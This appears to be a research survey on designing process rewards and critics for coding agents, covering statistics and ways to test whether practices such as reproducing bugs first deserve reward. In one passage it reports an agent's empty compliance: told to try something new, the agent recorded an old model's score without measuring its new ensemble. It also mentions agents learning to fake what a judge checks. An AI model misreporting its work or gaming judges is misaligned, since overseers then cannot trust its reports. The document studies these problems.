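Two models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, proposed behaviours that seemed to distinguish successful work from unsuccessful work. Experts then merged, split and reworded the proposals until they had 24. Thirteen are faults in the agent's work, nine describe the user's reaction, and two concern technical failures in the surrounding system. o3 labelled every segment without access to information about what later happened to the code. AdaPRA's judge lacks this safeguard.

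Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the project merged the change and by code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged version. If an agent writes 20 lines to repair `kernS` and a colleague replaces five of them before the merge, survival is 0.75. Only 6% of the segments had a merge result and 4% had a survival figure.

The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between work with and without each fault. The first two columns cover benchmark issues, where success means passing the tests. In real use, success depends on what happened to the code afterwards. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

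| Fault | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1* |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1* |
| Repeated the same failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Too little debugging | −18 | −15 | +2* |
| Too little analysis of existing material | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Added unrequested features | −2* | −5 | +4 |
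| Misplaced or unnecessary files | −2* | −3* | +6 |

Misunderstanding the user and analysing too little were the only faults associated with significantly lower success in all three settings. Too little testing was one of the strongest warning signs on the benchmarks but made almost no difference in real use. The strongest warning sign in real use was the user asking to remove or undo something; the success rate was 13 points lower in those cases. Such requests may help predict outcomes, but they aren't a working habit that a designer could reward.

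Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in real use to noisier measures of success and the difficulty of tracing an outcome to one part of a long conversation. Noise can hide a real effect, but it explains the significant reversals less convincingly. Perhaps agents get stuck in loops more often on large tasks, and coworkers are less willing to rewrite large contributions.

Some of the benchmark results are also nearly circular. The definition of an incomplete implementation includes code that doesn't work, so it is unsurprising that incomplete implementations fail tests. A designer can't tell from this finding how the agent should have worked.

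### Choosing between attempts

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, called a critic, to predict both the 24 labels and whether the work would succeed. They tested it on eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of attempt mattered on 148 issues, where some attempts passed and others failed.

A random choice succeeded on 57.9% of those issues. A critic trained only on code survival reached 63.6%, and one trained on survival and the behaviours reached 73.8%. Over all 500 issues, the better critic raised the success rate by less, from about 73% to 78%. The extra labels didn't help every critic. One that learned to predict the exact share of surviving code reached only 45.6%, well below random choice.

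The gain also shrinks when all the candidates come from one model. Choosing among four attempts improved on chance by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, compared with 14.8 when they came from the mixed pool. Part of the critic's success may come from favouring attempts by the model that succeeds more often. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the critic trained on behaviours still helped with both models, while the one trained only on survival did 8.1 points worse than chance on Opus.

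The critic was worse at picking training data than the outcome itself. Fine-tuning a model on segments the critic rated highly raised its resolve rate from 46.6% to 47.8%, while fine-tuning on an equal number of segments whose code had survived in full raised it to 50.4%. Outcome labels are scarce, so a critic could still be useful for the many segments without them.

### Criteria for one issue at a time

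General criteria can't cover what every bug needs, so in *SWE-TRACE* a model writes new criteria for each issue. For `kernS`, the rubric might require a change that gives `kern` a value before the function reads it. But it can still include the general habit of locating, editing and verifying in that order.

The scoring model learns from pairs of attempts. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, a second model preferred one attempt because its process looked better under the criteria. The score therefore mixes evidence from outcomes with a model's opinion of good work. The reward formula limits the damage that a poor opinion can do:

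- *γ + (1 − γ) × score* if the patch passes the tests
- *(1 − γ) × score* if it fails

The designer sets γ between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.8, passing attempts earn between 0.8 and 1 and failing ones between 0 and 0.2, so, as in SWE-RM, a failed repair can't outrank a successful one. The experiment tested all the criteria together, so it doesn't show whether the prescribed order contributed to the gains.

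In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare whole attempts instead of checking for named steps. The model being trained makes several attempts at an issue, then judges which is better in pairs that had the same test result. Among failed attempts, it prefers the one that made more useful progress, for example by searching the right part of the project, gathering useful evidence or making a plausible edit. Under this standard, a reproduction script should earn credit only for what it revealed.

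A statistical model turns these choices into a ranking. In the main version, the ranking moves a failed attempt's reward up or down by at most 0.15, and every passing attempt earns 1. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on test results alone had an average resolve rate of 31.0%, and adding the ranking raised this to 33.2%. With longer training, the rates were 32.1% without the ranking and 34.7% with it. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they were 34.4% and 35.5%.

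Wu and colleagues also tried random adjustments of the same size, which left the smaller model at 30.9%, so the gain probably didn't come from just varying the rewards. However, the judge is given the reference patch, so it may favour attempts closer to the known answer, as ByteDance's judge could. The agent's rate of testing after an edit rose only from 0.301 to 0.311, so more frequent testing can't explain much of the improvement.

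### Behaviour that accompanies success without causing it

A harmless habit can look damaging if an agent follows it more often on hard issues. In this invented example, an agent passes 80% of its attempts at easy issues and 20% at hard ones, whether or not it runs extra tests. Because it runs extra tests more often on hard issues, its attempts with extra tests have a lower overall pass rate.

| | Easy issues passed | Hard issues passed | All issues passed |
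|---|---|---|---|
| With extra tests | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |
| Without extra tests | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 |

In the totals, extra tests appear to lower the pass rate by 36 points, although they have no effect on either kind of issue. Chen and colleagues' agents ran their new tests more often on the issues they failed to solve, which may be the same pattern. Naik and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both remove this distortion by comparing attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues don't account for issue difficulty in the differences they report, so their description of the benchmark effects as "causal-looking" is too generous.

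Attempts at the same issue can still differ in ways that affect both the agent's habits and its success. Suppose that in one attempt at `kernS` the agent happens to notice early that `kern` has no value. It writes a fix with plenty of steps left, so it tests several inputs and tidies the patch. In another attempt it misreads the error message, searches the wrong files and runs out of steps. Testing and tidiness would then be associated with success, even if the early insight alone caused it. To find out whether testing helped, a designer would have to choose at random which attempts include it.

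AdaPRA's procedure adds a bias of its own, because the judge knows the result before it looks for explanations. It is instructed to look mainly for good behaviours in top attempts and mainly for faults in bottom ones. The program then discards the exceptions, which were 59 faults in top attempts and 53 good behaviours in bottom ones. Without those exceptions, researchers can't work out whether a habit is more common in successful attempts.

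Naik and colleagues checked whether the filter had lost anything important by having the judge match all 387 discarded behaviours to the 17 criteria. It matched 378, which is good evidence that the criteria cover the relevant subjects. But excellent record-keeping in a bottom attempt would also match the criterion on record-keeping, even though it is evidence against the value of keeping records.

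### How convention gets back in

The instructions for AdaPRA's judge already list kinds of behaviour that supposedly affect Kaggle results, including disciplined validation, efficient exploration and checks on the submission file, though the judge is meant to treat the list as a guide, not a checklist. Of the 17 criteria the judge produced, 11 match a rubric that experts wrote by hand. This overlap may mean that the experts were right, or that the judge learned the same conventions from the same kinds of text.

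Criteria can also come from the agent's own instructions. The four criteria with the most supporting behaviours are keeping a file of validation scores, submitting the model with the best score, validating honestly and saving predictions. The agent's standard instructions already required all four. The procedure may therefore have shown that the agent followed its instructions more closely in better attempts, which is useful to know but isn't a new standard of good work.

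A model can also write a plausible new criterion that is wrong. In a competition to predict the strength of concrete, the supervisor decided that the agent's predictions should vary at least 80% as much as the real values. Sound predictions normally vary less than the real values because they can't account for every cause, and at the agent's level of accuracy they would be expected to vary about 68% as much. The agent followed the supervisor's advice, and its error rose slightly, from 12.12 to 12.18. A later attempt achieved the task's best result, the 90.6th percentile, while failing the criterion.

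The supervisor never withdrew that criterion. Across the four runs in which it could change its rubric, it added 177 criteria, revised one and retired none. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor doesn't measure how each criterion affects the result, and propose giving it that information.

### Blind spots in the outcome

Criteria learned from a score can't reward anything that the score doesn't measure. AdaPRA's results include only the best of five attempts, so several criteria encourage the agent to try something different each time. A worse attempt doesn't lower the result, but it could do a lot of harm in a company that uses whichever model the agent delivers.

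This advice also led to a case of empty compliance. In a competition to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the agent had submitted the same model four times when the supervisor asked for something different. The agent then combined several models, but it recorded the old model's score and never measured the combination's accuracy. The supervisor objected repeatedly, without success. The agent's leaderboard percentile still rose from 32.8 to 52.4, so a procedure that learns from percentiles could count this attempt as a good example.

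Coding benchmarks also miss some of what matters in real work. Wang and colleagues trained one critic only on benchmark attempts and had it rank pieces of real work. Given one success and one failure, it ranked the success higher 45% to 48% of the time, depending on the measure of success, slightly worse than chance. It was also worse than chance at choosing between attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

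Their answer is to train on real outcomes, and the best critic then ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time when success was defined as code survival. But code can survive because nobody noticed its faults, and a merge may depend on whether a reviewer had time. If reviewers prefer changes that look tidy, a critic trained on their decisions can learn that preference, and the designer would again be rewarding a convention without having chosen it.

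## Testing a practice before rewarding it

None of the coding rewards described so far came with a test of an individual professional practice. The table compares these rewards and the antibiotic rule. A criterion can reward a practice's form (the agent ran a script before editing), its quality (the script triggered the bug) or the use of its result (the agent reran the script to check its fix).

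| Practice | Source | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents | What the criterion rewards | Own effect isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step debugging routine (Huang and colleagues) | Custom | No controlled test | 2.7 to 6.0 points more repairs with four criteria together | Mostly form | No |
| Self-testing (Peng and colleagues) | Custom | Indirect, from company teams using TDD | 0.6 points more repairs with seven criteria together | Mostly quality, some form and use | No |
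| Planning and discipline (Madiraju and Madiraju) | Management programmes | Better on difficult inputs, but slower | Almost no link with success within one harness | Mostly form | No |
| Test-driven development | Beck's method | No clear gain over testing in small steps afterwards | 17% good fixes test-first, 18% test-last | Form, if it checks only the order | Nearly, by instruction |
| Reproducing the bug first | Custom | No controlled test | Supplied tests helped in two experiments, not in a third | Form, quality or use, depending on the wording | No |
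| Small, reviewable patches | Code review | Quicker reviews, more useful comments | Checklists helped choose patches | Quality | No |
| Habits of successful attempts (Naik and colleagues) | Leaderboard results | None | 8.2 percentile points on easier tasks from supervision as a whole | All three | No |
| Antibiotics within four hours | Correlation in patient records | Inconsistent | None | Form | No |

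The experiments that changed an agent's instructions came closest to isolating the effect of a practice, but they involved no training. A designer could test a practice by changing the instructions first, since that takes fewer resources, and then by training an agent to follow it.

### State the claimed benefit

A practice may help in one respect and not in another, so the designer should write down the claimed benefit and how to measure it before testing the practice. Reproducing a bug first might lead to correct repairs more often, which the designer can measure with hidden tests. It might save steps, which the designer can count in the trajectories. It might also give the reviewer a useful test, which the designer would have to study reviewers to confirm. The designer should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify rewarding the practice, because some measure will often look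 favourable by chance.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, advises designers to check directly that a substitute measure tracks success on the real task. In *Reward Engine* (2026), three members of a "Jury" draft requirements before seeing any attempt, then revisit them after seeing some early attempts. Each resulting criterion is recorded with its source, the conditions under which it applies, and descriptions of failure, partial success and full success. For a disputed practice, the designer could also record whether the criterion rests on an experiment or on custom.

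### Vary the practice by instruction

The designer should first measure how often the agent already follows the practice. Mohsin and colleagues found that their untrained model reproduced the bug before editing in 94.4% of cases on SWE-bench Verified but only 7.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Asking this model to reproduce bugs first could hardly change its behaviour on SWE-bench Verified, so an experiment there would reveal little about the practice.

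Next, the same agent attempts every issue with and without the instruction to follow the practice, in random order and with the same software. The two sets of instructions should otherwise be identical. In Google's comparison of test order, for example, both sets should have required the agent to check that its test failed on the old code.

The designer also has to check whether the agent did as instructed. Liang and colleagues distinguish claiming to work test-first from running a failing test. They suggest asking whether the test existed before the code, could run in the original project, and failed because of the missing behaviour. A `kernS` test that failed because of a misspelled import would not pass the last check.

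The main comparison should still include every issue, whether or not the agent complied. Issues on which it complies may be easier than the rest, so selecting them would undo the benefit of random assignment. An effect is harder to detect if the agent ignores the instruction or follows the practice without being told. Gemini 3 Pro already wrote test files on 62.0% of the issues, so the instruction led it to write them on only another 36.8%. If the tests had raised its pass rate by 5 points on those additional issues, the overall rate would have risen by only 1.8 points.

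### Train with and without the one criterion

Telling an agent to follow a practice doesn't fully show what rewarding that practice would do, because training changes the agent's habits and gives it a reason to exploit the judge. The designer therefore needs to train two versions from the same model, with the same issues, number of attempts and number of updates. Only one version's reward includes the disputed criterion, and the other criteria have the same weights in both. The designer can also train a third version with the disputed criterion's scores shuffled among the attempts. If this version improves as much as the one trained with the real scores, the criterion was not responsible for the gain.

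Mohsin and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write a fix and a test for each issue, then evaluated it on 270 issues kept out of training. Rewarding only correct fixes gave a resolve rate of 39.6%. Adding a reward for tests that catch wrong patches raised it to 40.7%, and extra credit for the individual checks that caught them raised it to 43.0%. When the researchers shuffled that extra credit, the rate was 40.0%. They also included a small reward for reproducing the bug before editing, but their comparisons don't include a version without it, so its effect is unknown.

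### Measure correctness, cost and later maintenance

Hidden tests measure correctness, and stricter tests can catch some of the wrong patches that the hidden tests miss. The resources a practice uses include the agent's tokens and steps as well as the reviewer's time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens when told to write tests.

For measures such as token use, the designer can use the test that Naik and colleagues applied to leaderboard scores. They repeatedly swapped the two conditions' scores at random within each task to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed.

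Maintainability is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues leave to future research whether agents' tests remain useful alongside the finished patch. A designer could ask programmers or fresh agents to make a related change to code patched by each trained version, without telling them which version wrote the patch. After a repair to `kernS`, for instance, the next task might be to support a new kind of input. The designer would then compare how long the change takes and how often it breaks something. This would directly test the claim that small patches and permanent tests help whoever works on the code next.

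### Repeat the test for new models

A result for one model may not apply to its successor. The full reward used by Mohsin and colleagues raised the resolve rate by 4.0 points when they started from the original model, but by 7.8 points from a version already trained on selected attempts. They suggest the second version tried more varied repairs, so there were more differences for the reward to measure.

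A new harness is also a reason to repeat the test. Peng and colleagues trained a model on attempts made with mini-SWE-agent. The model resolved 57.9% of issues with that harness but only 19.0% with OpenHands. A practice that helps with one harness could easily be less useful with another.

### How many issues does a test need?

When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 gained 27 repairs and lost 27, so 54 of the 500 issues changed result. The other 446 provide no information about which instructions work better. If *b* issues improve, *c* get worse and there are *n* in total, then:

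*difference = (b − c) / n*

*standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n*

Here the difference is 0 and the standard error is √54/500, or 1.47 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ±2.9 points. Chen and colleagues got ±2.8 by resampling their data. An effect of two points in either direction could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

To plan an experiment, a designer usually aims for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size. The approximate number of paired issues is:

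*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²*

Here *d* is the share of issues whose result changes and *δ* is the size of the effect. With *d* = 0.108 and *δ* = 0.01, the test requires 7.84 × 0.108 / 0.0001, or roughly 8,500 issues. That is 17 times the size of SWE-bench Verified, and detecting a half-point effect would take four times as many. Some agents are less consistent than GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's results changed on 105 of the 500 issues, and at that rate detecting a one-point effect requires about 16,500 issues.

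The attempts need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $1,600 on 2,000 new attempts, so at that price 8,500 pairs of attempts would cost about $13,600. Finding enough suitable issues may be harder. Running the same 500 issues 17 times each would reduce the effect of chance, but the result would apply only to those 500.

The next table shows how many issues are needed to detect some of the reported gains if results change as often as GPT-5.2's did (10.8%) or as often as DeepSeek's did (21%).

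| Comparison | Gain in points | Issues tested | Needed at 10.8% | Needed at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, process reward | 0.6 | 500 (three runs) | 23,500 | 45,700 |
| Huang and colleagues, three candidates | 2.7 | 500 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| Huang and colleagues, stronger model | 3.8 | 500 | 590 | 1,100 |
| Huang and colleagues, five candidates | 6.0 | 500 | 240 | 460 |
| Mohsin and colleagues, full reward against correct fixes alone | 3.4 | 270 | 730 | 1,400 |

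Only the 6.0-point gain comes from an experiment large enough to detect it reliably, though the smaller gains may still be real. Peng and colleagues averaged three runs, so their estimate is steadier than the table implies. But even if averaging removed as much chance variation as possible, the margin would be about ±1.7 points at GPT-5.2's rate, nearly three times their gain.

Comparing trained agents is harder still, because the formula leaves out chance differences between training runs. If the 1.1-point gap that Slinko and colleagues saw between random seeds is typical, scores from single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Detecting a one-point effect would take about ten training runs of each version (2 × 7.84 × 0.8²), however many issues the designer used. This estimate is very rough, but few groups could do that many runs for every line of a rubric. A designer might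 therefore train only with practices that did well when given as instructions, or accept that the experiment can detect only large effects.

### Rating the evidence with GRADE

Medical guideline panels often rate evidence with GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. For each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, a panel rates its certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies traditionally start at low. The panel can lower the rating for any of five reasons:

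- The studies have flaws that could bias the result.
- Their results disagree.
- They concern different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- The estimate is imprecise.
- Researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, after considering harms, costs and what patients value.

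The evidence for the four-hour antibiotic rule would start at a rating of low because it was observational, and would probably fall to very low because the studies disagreed. The experiments on test-driven development (TDD) at F-Secure and Bittium would also rate poorly as evidence about agents. Santos and colleagues had every participant use the two methods in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The estimate was also imprecise, and the participants were new to TDD. Google's comparison of test order is more direct evidence about agents. It might start at high and drop two levels to low, one because only the test-first agent had to confirm that its test failed, and the other because the experiment covered one model at one company.

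GRADE doesn't produce reward weights, but a designer could adapt it. As a proposal, the weight *w* on a practice could be:

*w = certainty factor × benefit that the hidden tests miss*

The factor might be 1 for high certainty, 0.5 for moderate, 0.25 for low and 0 for very low. The designer would express the benefit in correct repairs. Suppose a team would give up 4 correct repairs in 100 to have a useful test in every patch. The benefit is then 0.04. If reviewers' opinions are the only evidence that the tests are useful, certainty might be low, and *w* would be 0.01. A good trial showing that the tests prevent later faults could raise *w* to 0.04.

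The exact sizes of these discount factors are arbitrary, but there are two reasons to discount. Designers tend to pick practices whose estimates look good, and those estimates are more likely to be too high. A practice also becomes less informative once agents earn rewards for appearing to follow it. If an estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, discounting it would lower the expected benefit. The method also requires a training procedure that preserves the size of *w*, which dividing by the group's standard deviation may not do.

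### Options when the evidence stays mixed

The simplest option is to leave the practice out of the reward. Peng and colleagues' outcome-only agent resolved just three fewer issues than the one with a process reward, so the measured loss can be small. However, the agent has no incentive to provide benefits that the tests don't measure, and it still learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails.

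A conditional criterion rewards the practice only where it is likely to help. *SWE-TRACE* does this by writing a separate rubric for each issue. The supervisor built by Naik and colleagues rates how relevant each criterion is to the task and the current stage of work, and estimates the probability that the agent has met it. It reports a criterion only if the relevance is at least 0.5 and the probability is below 0.6. An earlier version reported everything, and the agent acted much the same whether or not the report contained a failure.

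Rewarding a practice only under the right conditions requires a judge to recognise those conditions, which an agent might learn to fake. Testing the practice also requires collecting more issues, because only some meet the conditions. If 30% of issues are intermittent crashes, a designer who needs 8,500 such crashes has to collect about 28,000 issues.

A designer can reward what a step is supposed to achieve instead of the step itself. Mohsin and colleagues do this for testing. They use fixed rules and a second model to create altered versions of the agent's patch, then keep those that fail the official tests. The agent's reward is the share of these wrong patches that its test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches them all, and is reduced if the test misjudges the agent's own patch. For `kernS`, a test that checks only for the crash might catch two of eight wrong patches, for a reward of 0.25.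 A test that checks the returned expression for several inputs might catch all eight, for a reward of 1.5. The agent can write either test before or after the fix.

With the full reward, 41.7% of the patches that the agent's tests accepted were correct, compared with 28.5% when training rewarded only correct fixes. But the method requires official tests, a capable second model and many extra test runs. The tests also rejected only 74% of wrong repairs written by other systems, though they rejected 91% of artificial wrong patches made with familiar rules.

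A more cautious option is to use the practice only to break ties among attempts that pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* cites Posterior-GRPO, which makes a preference reward depend on whether the code runs successfully. Mohsin and colleagues use a looser version, giving a reward of up to 0.2 for reproducing the bug first, but only if the patch is correct or the test gets credit for catching wrong patches. A correct patch receives 3.0, and all the other parts together can vary by at most 2.6, so a wrong patch never outranks a correct one. Without the condition on the smaller rewards, the resolve rate fell from 43.0% to 41.1%, a difference of only five issues.

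A strict tie-break can't use failed attempts, and it still penalises passing attempts that skip the practice. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering applies to the rewards and doesn't determine whether training encourages or discourages each attempt.

Finally, the designer can openly require the practice because users want it, without claiming that it leads to more correct repairs. Cheng and colleagues do this at Google, where code owners want a reproduction test with each fix. They rank a patch with a good fix and a good test first, then a good fix alone, then no patch at all. Their mildest rule for favouring tests had small effects. It lowered the share of fixable bugs for which the system chose a good fix from 81% to 79%, and raised the share of selected patches with both a good fix and a correct test from 8% to 10%. Stricter rules yielded more tests but fewer good fixes.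 If the designer reports this trade-off, users can decide whether to accept it.

A designer could train for this by requesting a reproduction test in some tasks but not in others, and rewarding the agent for following each task's instructions. This would require more varied training data and a judge that checks the request as well as the work. But a team that didn't want the tests could then stop asking for them without retraining the agent.
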